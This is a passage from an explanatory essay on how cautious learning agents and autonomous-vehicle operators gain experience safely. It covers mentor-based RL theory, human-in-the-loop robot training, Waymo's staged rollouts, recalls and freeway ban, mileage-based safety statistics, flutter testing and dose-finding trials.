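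The proof of the third result uses an environment much like the "hell" in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. This environment is identical to the true one, except that the reward is zero forever once the event happens. If β is high enough to keep this environment among the models the agent considers, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

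This protection fails with probability at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the twin's prior probability. If w is one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to keep the risk to 1 percent. With β at 0.95, the bound is useless unless w is above 5 percent. Cohen and Hutter propose letting the mentor choose all the actions for an initial period and treating the agent's beliefs at the end of it as its prior. This can raise the probability of the true environment and, in proportion, that of the twin. If w reaches one in a thousand, a β of 0.99999 is enough to keep the risk to 1 percent.

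The theorem covers harmless events as well as disasters. Driving over wet leaves for the first time is an unprecedented event, so a pessimistic enough robot will probably not do it until the mentor has. Cohen and Hutter also show that the probability that the agent ever takes an action the mentor would never take goes to zero as β approaches 1.

The agent can still improve on the mentor by favoring the better of the mentor's actions. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses the better action more than half the time.

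These guarantees assume that the true environment is among the countably many models the agent considers, that the mentor's policy is among the mentor models, and that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The mentor also has to be available whenever the agent asks. A large enough set of models makes the first assumption almost harmless, but the calculations are feasible only with very simple models. The first two results also don't show how long the agent takes to match its mentor.

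### Counting the requests

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives up some of that generality in exchange for a limit on the number of requests. The agent considers a finite number of hypotheses, each describing both a world with finitely many states and actions and the policy of the advisor, Kosoy's word for the mentor. The advisor must never take an action that destroys value in the long run, and in every state it must take the best action with probability above some minimum ε.

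The agent samples a hypothesis, follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while, then samples again. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses it has not yet discarded as too improbable. If the advisor would never take that action under any of them, the agent delegates the decision to the advisor. The agent thus infers safety from what the advisor is willing to do. The delivery robot may cross the leaves once the engineer would cross them at least occasionally under every remaining hypothesis.

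If each step's reward counts a fraction α less than the one before, the agent looks roughly 1/α steps ahead. Kosoy proves that the number of delegations grows as α^(−1/4) and total regret as α^(−3/4). For an agent that looks 10,000 steps ahead, these powers are 10 and 1,000. The bound on delegations multiplies that 10 by other factors, which come to about 430 with ten hypotheses, four actions and ε = 0.1, and by a constant of unstated size. The slow growth is more informative than the totals. An agent that looks 10,000 times further ahead needs only ten times as many delegations.

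Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can end up performing much better than its advisor. In a bandit problem, where no action is ruinous, even an advisor who chooses at random meets the conditions.

### Asking when a situation looks unfamiliar

A real robot never sees exactly the same state twice, so it can't ask about every state. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) assumes that the mentor's answers carry over to similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in another situation, the probability of catastrophe in that round differs from what it would be if the mentor acted by at most L times the distance between the two situations. Like the L used to grow a safe region, this L limits a rate of change, but the agent doesn't need to know its value. It only has to measure how far the present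 situation is from earlier ones.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. Suppose situations are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent predict the right action in another. The agent faces a million situations and asks about 1,000 of them. It gets no answer in at least 9,000 sections, so it guesses there and makes about 450,000 wrong choices. With L = 1, each wrong choice in the paper's construction has an average risk of catastrophe of only 1 in 40,000. But the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe across all of them is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor would have caused none.

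The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn from examples. The agent makes few mistakes because it learns to predict the mentor, and it keeps each mistake small by asking for help in unfamiliar situations. As the planned run gets longer, the rate of asking and the total increase in the probability of catastrophe over the mentor's both approach zero.

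*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, in a world where actions have lasting effects and nobody resets the agent. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and follows her own course. If the agent ruins itself on the first day, everything the mentor earns afterwards counts against it. Cohen and Hutter's first result is more lenient because, like asymptotic optimality, it compares the two from the agent's current situation.

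The algorithm works as follows:

1. A default learner, which predicts the mentor's choices, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it takes the proposed action, and occasionally asks anyway to improve its predictions.

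The robot's default learner might propose to keep driving over wet leaves. If wet leaves are too different from dry pavement, a hundred records of the engineer choosing to keep driving over pavement don't help. The robot needs a record of her doing so over something more like leaves.

The number of questions and the regret both grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The table shows how the number of questions grows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

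| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million steps | Length of run needed to bring the share down to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 2 | 10% | 10¹² steps |
| 5 | 32% | 10²⁴ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs the mentor to answer too many questions, and it requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a state is, which nobody has. They expect that a data set collected beforehand would greatly reduce the number of questions, because the mentor's answers would no longer have to cover the whole space.

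The four approaches compare as follows:

| | Main assumptions | Requests for help | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models | Probability falls to zero, at no stated rate | At least the mentor's value in the limit, and probably no unprecedented events |
| Kosoy | Finitely many hypotheses, states and actions; an advisor who is always safe and sometimes optimal | Grow as α^(−1/4) | Average reward approaches the best possible |
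| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Answers carry over to similar situations; the mentor's policy is learnable | Grow as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | Nearly as safe as the mentor |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The same, in a world where actions have lasting effects | Grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | Average reward approaches the mentor's |

The agents in the last two rows learn only from the mentor's answers and never see their own rewards. If the engineer always takes the detour out of habit, the agents will learn to take it too, and they will see no evidence that crossing is better.

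### People who interrupt

In practice, the mentor often decides when to step in. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person watch an agent learn Atari games for four hours and block actions that would lead to a catastrophe. They then trained a second program to imitate the person's decisions and take over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple, this prevented all of them without affecting what the agent learned. An ordinary learning agent failed because it forgot earlier lessons as it learned new ones. Saunders and colleagues concluded that their method would not scale to harder environments because it would take too much human labour.

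Blocking suits bold learners better than cautious ones. If a robot always goes round the leaves, an engineer watching it has nothing to block, so she could supervise it for a year without adding any data about leaves. And if she or the imitating program blocks a harmless action, the agent gets no data showing that it was harmless, just as a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

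A person who can take over a robot's controls can also lead it somewhere new. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that teaches robot arms this way. The operator first gives about 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises by trial and error, and the operator can take control at any moment with a hand-held device. The robot learns from the demonstrations, its own attempts and the operator's corrections.

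The tasks included flipping an object in a pan and assembling a computer motherboard and an IKEA shelf. After 1 to 2.5 hours of training per task, the robots succeeded nearly every time on almost all the tasks. Robots that only imitated the same amount of human data succeeded about half as often on average and took 1.8 times as long. An earlier system by the same group used demonstrations but no corrections, and Luo and colleagues found that corrections were crucial for the harder tasks.

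Later results are more mixed. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) compared HIL-SERL with a new method, PACT, on five tasks of its own. Training took an average of 81 minutes for HIL-SERL and 63 for PACT. On the hardest task, an assembly task, HIL-SERL succeeded 10 percent of the time after 140 minutes, and PACT succeeded 62.5 percent of the time after 122 minutes. Two hours of a person's attention therefore do not reliably produce a robot that can work alone.

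None of these robots was pessimistic. HIL-SERL tries random actions, and its designers built a low-level controller to make that safe. The experiments show that a person can greatly speed up learning in a protected workspace, but they don't test whether corrections free a cautious robot from a pessimism trap, or whether a person can react in time when a mistake would be fatal.

### What a familiarization period has to specify

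If the delivery robot's manufacturer wants to use a period of supervised driving to end the detours, it has to decide which situations to cover, when the supervision ends and who pays for it.

The manufacturer cannot cover every situation. Five levels each of wetness, leaf depth and slope give 125 combinations, which an engineer could work through, but ten such features give nearly ten million. The manufacturer can keep the list short by including only situations where the robot's uncertainty changes its route, and by assuming that neighbouring combinations are similar, though some may differ more than expected.

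The list should also include situations a good driver would never get into. An engineer who steers perfectly along the middle of the path leaves no record of how to recover from a skid towards the edge. DAgger, an older method that *UniIntervene++* (2026) reviews, deals with this by letting the learner act and asking the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. HIL-SERL's corrections also cover such states.

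To decide when to stop supervising the delivery robot, the manufacturer should count how many times it crosses the leaves by itself, and treat every intervention during a crossing as a failure. The intervention rate, which the PACT paper defines as the share of steps in which a person is in control, can be misleading here. If crossing the leaves takes 30 seconds of a 20-minute trip, the rate is only 2.5 percent even when the engineer drives the whole crossing. If the robot takes the detour, the rate is zero, but the robot has learned nothing about the leaves.

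The number of supervised crossings the robot needs depends on the stakes. When ruin was worth −1,000, it needed 128 safe trials to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was acceptable. A plan that allows one intervention needs 203 trials. These figures assume that the supervised crossings are typical of later ones and that the engineer steps in whenever the robot would otherwise have failed. If she also steps in when it would have crossed safely, the risk estimate is too high and the supervised period lasts longer than necessary.

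At five minutes each, 128 crossings take almost 11 hours of the engineer's time. The path saves the robot four minutes a day, or about 24 hours a year. For a single robot, the supervision pays for itself within a year if an hour of her time costs less than about 2.3 hours of the robot's. The case for supervision is much stronger if a hundred robots can use the data, but the customer who pays for the first robot's supervision gets only a hundredth of the benefit. Reviewers in the bandit model had the same reason not to try an unpopular product, since most of the benefit would have gone to later customers. The manufacturer has a better reason to pay because it gains from the whole fleet.

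Researchers are also trying to reduce the attention that supervision requires. In UniIntervene++, a second learning program decides when to intervene, what correction to make and when to return control, with human takeover as a backstop. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents AutoSERL, which replaces human interventions with automatic ones. It reached a 100 percent success rate on five of six tasks with no more training time than HIL-SERL. But an automatic supervisor must itself know what is safe, so it still needs a source of safety knowledge about wet leaves.

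An agent without a mentor can sometimes learn on its own. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain from acting when a situation looks unfamiliar. This agent can learn effectively under some conditions, but if every situation is far from what it already knows, it has no safe way to find out when acting would be beneficial.

### Places the mentor avoids

A mentor fills the gaps in an agent's experience only if she goes where the agent doesn't. If the engineer also dislikes wet leaves, she will steer around them whenever the robot asks her to drive, and after a year of requests it will have learned nothing more about driving on them.

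Kosoy's conditions suggest that the advisor can take the best action rarely, as long as the probability is above ε. If the engineer crosses on one delegated trip in a hundred, the robot will wait about a hundred such trips on average for its first crossing. Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations also grows as ε gets smaller. In familiarization, the manufacturer can avoid this wait by giving the engineer a list of the places where the robot is most uncertain and asking her to drive there, instead of having her do some of the deliveries.

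The engineer may have a good reason to refuse, such as a broken kerb she has seen under the leaves. Her refusal is then useful evidence, but only if the robot can tell it from a refusal made out of habit. In the 2025 algorithm, the robot receives the same answer, "take the detour", in both cases. The engineer could record her reason so that the manufacturer knows which places to test again with another driver or another vehicle.

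Cohen and Hutter offer a different reply, which they call informal. People often miss patterns in their surroundings that the available evidence makes 99 percent certain. An agent that is 99 percent pessimistic could use those patterns and might do much better than its mentor. This is plausible for patterns in things the mentor does anyway, but it doesn't help with the leaves if there is no evidence about them.

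### Mentors who make mistakes

The guarantees in the 2024 and 2025 papers are relative to the mentor, so they allow an agent to be reckless if its mentor is. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no mentor is almost always safe in it.

Even a good mentor's corrections can be late or unclear. In an experiment in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), people taught a robot arm its safety limits by correcting its movements. The teaching succeeded in 84 percent of trials, after an average of about seven corrections. The paper lists noisy signals and delays between the correction and the robot's recorded state among the possible causes of failure. If a robot is moving at one metre per second, a half-second delay would attach the engineer's correction to a spot half a metre beyond the one that worried her.

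Asking a mentor the same question several times and taking the majority answer reduces the effect of random errors. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), which studies a different problem, gives a formula for how often to repeat each question so that every majority answer is probably right. To limit the chance of any wrong majority to 5 percent across 100 questions, a mentor who errs 10 percent of the time has to answer each question 25 times. A mentor who errs 30 percent of the time has to answer each one 97 times, or 9,700 answers in total.

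Repetition doesn't help if the mentor makes the same mistake every time. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) analyses a learner that works out how to correct each expert's answers while deciding which answers are worth requesting. For example, if an engineer always overestimates grip by a tenth, the learner can correct for that. But to discover the error, it has to find out how much grip there really was. An engineer who never crosses the leaves because they wrongly think it's dangerous doesn't provide that information.

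A mentor who acts for the agent may also be safer than one who watches and interrupts it. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if she would never carry out such a series herself. An agent that hands over the decision relies on her habits rather than on her ability to foresee the disaster.

### When the supervisor leaves

Data from supervised driving include the supervisor's help, which the robot will not have later. Suppose the robot steers towards the kerb, the engineer takes over, and the delivery succeeds 50 steps later, for a reward of 1. With a discount of 1 percent per step, a learner that treats this like any other success values the steering mistake at about 0.61, even though it would have been worth nothing without the engineer. *ReF-HIL* (2026) identifies this as a weakness of learning from human rescues.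 It trains a separate reference on successful human actions and uses it to correct the values of the robot's actions.

RLIF, another method that *UniIntervene++* reviews, gives the robot a negative reward at the moment a person steps in. The robot then learns to avoid the mistake even though the trip ended well, and the person's own driving doesn't have to be near perfect. But a nervous supervisor can create a new pessimism trap. If she takes the controls as soon as she sees leaves, the robot learns to avoid them, and it has no reason to go back to them once she is gone.

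A manufacturer can reduce both problems by dividing the period into two parts. In the first, the engineer steers, corrects and demonstrates as much as she likes. In the second, the robot drives as it will later, and she takes over only to prevent real damage, like a safety driver in a robotaxi. Only crossings from the second part count towards the 128. If she works only in daylight, these crossings provide no direct evidence about how well the robot's cameras can find the edge of the path at night.

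## Opening operating domains in stages

Once engineers have steered one delivery robot over wet leaves often enough, its manufacturer has to decide where the rest of the fleet may go alone. The places, conditions and tasks in which a system may act without supervision make up its operating domain, which the car industry calls the operational design domain. Operators usually widen it in stages:

1. Define the present domain, including its roads, speeds, hours and weather.
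2. Collect data just outside it, with a person aboard who can take over.
3. Compare the results with a threshold chosen in advance.
4. Open the new part to a limited group.
5. Monitor what happens there.
6. Widen the domain further, or withdraw from the new part.

Suppose the robots may drive only on dry pavement. The manufacturer supervises 128 crossings of wet leaves. If no robot needs rescuing, it lets five robots cross alone for a month before allowing all hundred to. The planning software can stay as pessimistic as before about everything else, because people now decide where the robots gain experience. This works only if those people are willing to test conditions outside the current domain, and if the conditions they test are representative of what the fleet will meet later.

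### From mapped streets to public rides

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company and the largest such operator in the United States, takes each new city through similar steps. *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) describes them in order. Waymo maps the streets, spends months driving with specialists aboard, then runs driverless cars for its own employees and finally admits the public. Three cities had got this far by late 2026:

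| City | Person at the wheel | Driverless, employees only | Public rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | From July 2025 | Not by October 2026 | No date announced |
| Detroit | From November 2025 | From October 2026 | No date announced |
| Denver | Winter of 2025–26 | From July 2026 | From 1 September 2026 |

Hunt (2026) reported that people first drove Waymo's cars manually in Philadelphia, and that the software took over in December 2025 with a driver still in the seat. Ten months later, the drivers were still there. PhillyVoice, in *After testing in Philly for more than a year, Waymo won't offer* (2026), reported that Waymo's state certification covered only cars with a safety driver, and that the company would not say when it would take the next step, which frustrated members of the City Council. Waymo may have lacked evidence, permission or a commercial reason to hurry, and an outsider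 can't easily tell which.

Waymo opened its service faster in Denver. Its employees were the first passengers in driverless cars there, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*, and less than two months later the company let in selected members of the public. It added more on a rolling basis, according to Prentzel's (2026) *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*. By late 2026 it had 60 vehicles, a little over 1 percent of its national fleet, on 50 square miles of the city.

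Starting with employees limits who rides in the driverless cars, and employees can report problems directly to the engineers. It doesn't protect pedestrians and drivers outside the cars. Running a small number of cars on a small number of streets limits their exposure.

Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars* gives examples of what the monitoring step turns up. Police had responded to four minor crashes, none of them Waymo's fault. But one car had driven into a farmers' market because somebody had moved a road-closure sign and the car treated the sign as the edge of the road. Others had driven into active paving work, including wet asphalt. Few engineers would have thought to test for a moved sign. Colorado let Waymo certify its own safety by ticking a box, so the company had set the threshold that these cars passed.

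### Snow from other cities

Waymo wanted Denver partly for its cold weather, but the winter of 2025–26 was warm and dry. The specialists were ready to collect data just outside the operating domain but didn't get the conditions they needed.

*Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (Fish, 2026) reports Waymo's answer that what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet. The company pointed to lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast, conditions on which it had been collecting data for years. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports tens of thousands of miles driven in snow, in places such as upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also describes closed courses where Waymo deliberately makes cars lose traction on ice, and simulations of rare events such as a heavy snowfall in New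 Orleans.

This uses outside data in place of local experience, and it assumes that snow in one city is much like snow in another. That assumption is probably good for tyres on ice, but it is weaker for how people respond to snow. Waymo can't learn from a winter in Minneapolis when Denver will plough a given street. Hunt reported that Waymo was still learning how each city handles ploughing, closures and changes to public transport, and was still working on where to let passengers out when a snowbank is in the way.

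Waymo opened its public service in Denver before its cars had been through a snowy winter there. It says it sets guidelines for when its vehicles operate, based on local conditions, so it can keep them off the road in a storm. That is sensible for the first storm, but if Waymo did the same in every storm, it would never learn how its cars handle local snow without a driver, just as the delivery robot would never learn about the leaves.

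### Freeways, opened and closed twice

Freeways show withdrawal, the last step of the procedure, more clearly than any city does. In November 2025 Waymo began offering freeway trips in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reported that riders who had opted in to new features would get access first and others would follow gradually.

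In May 2026 the company stopped these trips because its cars had driven into construction zones. It recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the trips in July, according to the timeline in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). The repair did not prevent further incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) quotes recall documents that list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing the traffic.

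On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard" though nobody had been hurt. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in every other market, and on 19 November it filed a recall of its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. It had not finished a remedy, so its interim remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

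Withdrawing also stops the supply of data. A fleet that stays off freeways has neither incidents nor successes in closed lanes there, so ordinary service can't show whether a new version of the software works. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem. CBS News, in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, reported that Waymo would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which returns it to the second step of the procedure. Engadget adds that these tests may take place outside California. If they do, the case for reopening Californian freeways will depend partly on how closely closures in other states resemble the ones near Burlingame.

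The first repair also gives reason for caution about the third step. The DMV said that the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo updated its software in late 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses, but that most of the violations under federal investigation happened after that update. A repair changes the system, so the repaired system needs its own test before the domain reopens.

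### Flooded roads inside the domain

The freeway failures happened in a part of the domain that Waymo had opened recently and was watching, but its cars also failed on ordinary streets that had flooded. On 4 April 2026 an empty robotaxi in San Antonio got stuck in high water. On 20 April another drove onto a flooded road, and Salado Creek carried it away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026).

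Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could detect something without stopping the car. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that a car could slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, according to *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (International Business Times UK, 2026). *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (KSAT, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended service in the city until September while it worked on software that included flood detection, and opened the service to all riders on 14 October.

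The map showed that the street was inside the operating domain, and rain presumably was too, but the combination of this street with this much rain was new. An operating domain has many dimensions, so a change in the weather can take a car outside familiar conditions even on a road it has driven many times. Water also breaks the smoothness assumption behind methods that expand a safe region step by step, because a car can drive safely through a series of shallow puddles and then reach what looks like another puddle but may be a creek.

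### Permits, and the operator that lost them

Regulators add gates of their own. California has three permits, for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. Until recently an operator didn't need a set number of miles to move from one to the next. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists the new minimums:

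| Vehicle | Miles with a driver before driverless permits | Further driverless miles before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Low-speed, under 25 mph | 10,000 | None listed |
| Ordinary car | 50,000 | None listed |
| Heavy truck | 500,000 | 500,000 |

For each of the truck's two totals, only 100,000 miles have to be in California, so the state accepts outside data as well.

An operator also needs approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, to carry paying passengers. The Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records how Waymo's domain grew after its first driverless approval in August 2023, which covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County.

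| Addition | DMV approval | Commission approval | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of Los Angeles, more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 50 |
| More of the Peninsula, including San José | 17 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 63 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle | 21 November 2025 | 14 August 2026 | 266 |

Waymo took 68 of those 266 days to apply. During the rest, commission staff asked how it kept unaccompanied children out of its cars and protected riders during breakdowns in service, and they rejected protests about taxi jobs and local control as outside the review's scope. The staff's questions may be good ones, but the DMV is responsible for judging whether the cars drive safely, so the paperwork about passengers added during the wait gave no evidence about driving.

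Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, went through the same approval stages. In August 2023, days after the commission let it run around the clock, its cars froze at intersections, blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire engine. The DMV could then only suspend or revoke a permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. On 2 October a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. Cruise lost its permits after claims that it had shown officials the video only up to the moment before the dragging. It never regained permission to drive without a human, and General Motors closed the service.

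The new rules let the DMV restrict an operator without taking away its permit. It can now limit how many cars run, and at what hours, on which roads and in what weather, or require a driver in the seat again. The operator can submit data to ask for the limit to be lifted. Waymo's freeway ban is a limit of this kind. Waymo could still drive on surface streets, where it gets most of its experience, whereas Cruise stopped collecting driverless data when it lost its permit. But the case against Cruise was also about honesty, and a wider range of penalties doesn't remove the need for it, because the regulator can't monitor a company properly without seeing the whole video.

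### How many clean miles are enough

The mileage minimums look substantial until one asks what they can prove. Suppose a vehicle has a failure with probability r on each mile, independently. The probability of n miles with no failure is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below r, a tester needs enough clean miles to bring that probability down to 0.05:

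e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r.

The 128 crossings come from this formula, with r at 2.3 percent. RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied it to deaths on American roads, which came to 1.09 per 100 million miles. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to drive that far.

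That is the best case, with no deaths. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, instead of only showing that it is below a limit, requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

| Miles without a failure | What they show with 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | Fewer than one failure per 17,000 miles |
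| 500,000 | Fewer than one per 167,000 miles |
| 220 million | Fewer than one per 73 million miles |
| 275 million | Fewer than one per 92 million miles, the human rate for deaths |

The first row is California's minimum for an ordinary car. Driving that distance may screen out crude faults, but it can't establish anything about deaths. The third row is the distance Waymo said in July 2026 it had driven without a human driver. Even if no deaths had occurred over that distance, it would fall short of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

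Waymo also drove these miles with several versions of its software, mostly in warm cities and mostly before it opened freeways. Strictly, the count should restart at zero for each new version and each new kind of road. Nobody counts that strictly, because a new version can probably do most of what the old one could. But the evidence for safety then depends partly on that assumption. Waymo has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, for example. Counted on their own, even 90,000 such miles without a serious failure would show only that serious failures in snow happen less than once in 30,000 miles.

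### The trap at the level of the institution

Suppose a state refused to allow driverless cars until they had shown a lower death rate than human drivers on public roads. Showing this would take 275 million miles, which only a large driverless fleet could cover in a reasonable time, and the state won't allow one. The ban therefore prevents the state from resolving the uncertainty that led to it, even though every official involved could be acting reasonably.

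Test cars with safety drivers can supply some of the miles needed to judge safety, but the drivers sometimes step in, so part of the record reflects the car and driver together. Refusing to allow driverless cars is a trap only if the cars are in fact safe enough. Waymo claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which suggests that a blanket refusal would by now have led to more serious crashes. However, that figure comes from the company itself and covers the domains it had opened.

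There are three usual replies, and operators tend to combine them.

A tester can also use surrogate measures, which count events that are less serious and much more common than fatal crashes. If an event is ten thousand times as frequent as a fatal crash, 27,500 miles without it are enough to show that the car's rate is below the human rate. The closed-lane incidents served this purpose, because they injured nobody but gave the DMV a reason to act before a car encountered a road worker.

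A common event may not be a reliable guide to a rare one. For example, California's new rules require test operators to report hard braking on faster roads. Frequent hard braking can be a sign of late detection, but a car that doesn't detect a worker at all won't brake for him. A low count could therefore mean that the car detects people early or that it misses them entirely. California has also dropped its reports of disengagements, the moments when a test driver or the system switches the software off, and now collects reports of cars that stop in a live lane and need rescuing. These reports are useful because they include cases where caution has itself become a hazard. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic signals, and Waymo's cars stopped in the road.

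The count also has to be divided by the miles driven. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as more of its cars took to the road, while its crashes per million miles were falling. A falling average can still hide poor performance in one part of the domain. Closed freeway lanes account for a tiny share of the miles Waymo drives, so a company could fail in most of them without much effect on its overall record.

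Simulation software can produce millions of miles of driving overnight, including driving through snow in New Orleans. Waymo's simulator, which combines the company's own records with outside video, can fill some gaps. Simulated miles count towards the 275 million only to the extent that simulated failures match real ones. Someone has to check that match on real roads, which is hardest for the situations the fleet has avoided.

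The third reply is to accept that the proof will come late and limit the damage in the meantime by keeping exposure small. After n clean miles, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so the operator should expect at most three failures in the next n miles. Each stage can therefore double the total distance without raising that limit on expected failures. Starting from 50,000 miles, thirteen doublings are enough to pass 275 million. Multiplying the total by ten each time would take only four stages, but the limit would rise to 27 expected failures per stage.

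Three scraped bumpers in the second 50,000 miles would be tolerable for what the operator learns, but three deaths would be a catastrophe, and clean miles alone can't rule them out. In practice, the operator goes ahead because it has other reasons to think the real number is far lower, such as years of driving elsewhere, closed-course tests and an engineering analysis of how the car can fail. Small exposure keeps the harm bearable if the operator is wrong, but a clean record at that scale doesn't prove it right, since a fleet of 60 cars may run for years without having the failure that a fleet of 4,000 has within a month.

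### How test pilots widen an envelope

Aircraft makers faced this problem long before robotaxis. A new aircraft has an envelope, the range of speeds, altitudes and loads at which pilots may fly it. The first flights stay well inside the envelope, and the crew then moves outward in small steps. Engineers on the ground watch the measurements and decide after each test point whether to allow the next.

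One of the main dangers is flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can tear off a wing. Below the speed at which flutter begins, a disturbed wing shakes briefly and settles. The closer the aircraft gets to that speed, the longer the wing usually takes to settle. So the crew shakes the structure at each speed, measures how fast the motion dies away, and uses the trend to predict the result at the next speed. If the trend suggests that flutter is near, the pilot slows down.

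This is much more efficient than counting clean miles. The crew has a reliable way back and a continuous measure of how near the danger is, like the delivery robot's spare grip. As with the turn-off phenomenon, caution can prevent learning, so the crew has to shake the wing hard enough to get a readable response. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) traces the method to Germany in 1935 and reports that a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during such tests in 1938. Small increments offer much less protection against some kinds of flutter, which set in abruptly with little loss of damping beforehand.

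A robotaxi approaching a closed lane has no equivalent of damping. It may handle ninety closures properly and drive into the next because the cones stand in an unusual pattern. Engineers can look for a similar measure, such as how late the software classifies a closure, but they have to show that it gets worse before failures begin.

### How dose-finding trials get stuck

In the first trials of many cancer drugs, doctors look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose that keeps the risk of severe side effects within an accepted limit. They usually start low and go up in steps, treating a few patients at each dose. It seems only ethical to give each new patient the dose that looks best so far.

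*The treatment versus experimentation dilemma in dose finding studies* (Azriel, Mandel and Rinott, 2011) proves that a trial run like this can't be relied on to find the right dose, however many patients it treats, unless the doctors make very strong assumptions about how risk rises with dose. Like the greedy bandit agent, the trial can get stuck because a dose that nobody receives produces no new results.

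Suppose the limit is severe side effects in one patient in three, and the true risk is 20 percent at a low dose and 30 percent at a high dose. The high dose is the right choice. Three patients try it, and two of them have severe side effects, which happens about 19 percent of the time. The high dose now appears to have a risk of 67 percent, so the doctors go back to the low one. The low dose's observed risk settles near 20 percent, and they have no reason to try the high dose again.

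Strong assumptions can get such a trial unstuck. If the doctors knew the exact shape of the dose-risk curve, they could calculate the risk at the high dose from a precise result at the low one. Azriel and colleagues instead propose randomly assigning some patients to other doses, less and less often. The share of patients on the right dose can then approach 100 percent, and the estimate of which dose is right becomes reliable.

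The parallel with freeways is fairly close. A regulator that always permits whichever domain looks best on present evidence might close the freeways after a bad autumn, watch the surface streets go well for ten years, and never have a reason to reconsider. The plan therefore has to include some exploration. With cars, exploration needn't be random, and it can be much safer than in the drug trial because a specialist at the wheel can stop a bad test halfway, while a patient can't undo a dose. However, road workers may be exposed to the risk without having agreed to take part, unlike the patients in the trial.

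### A paused model

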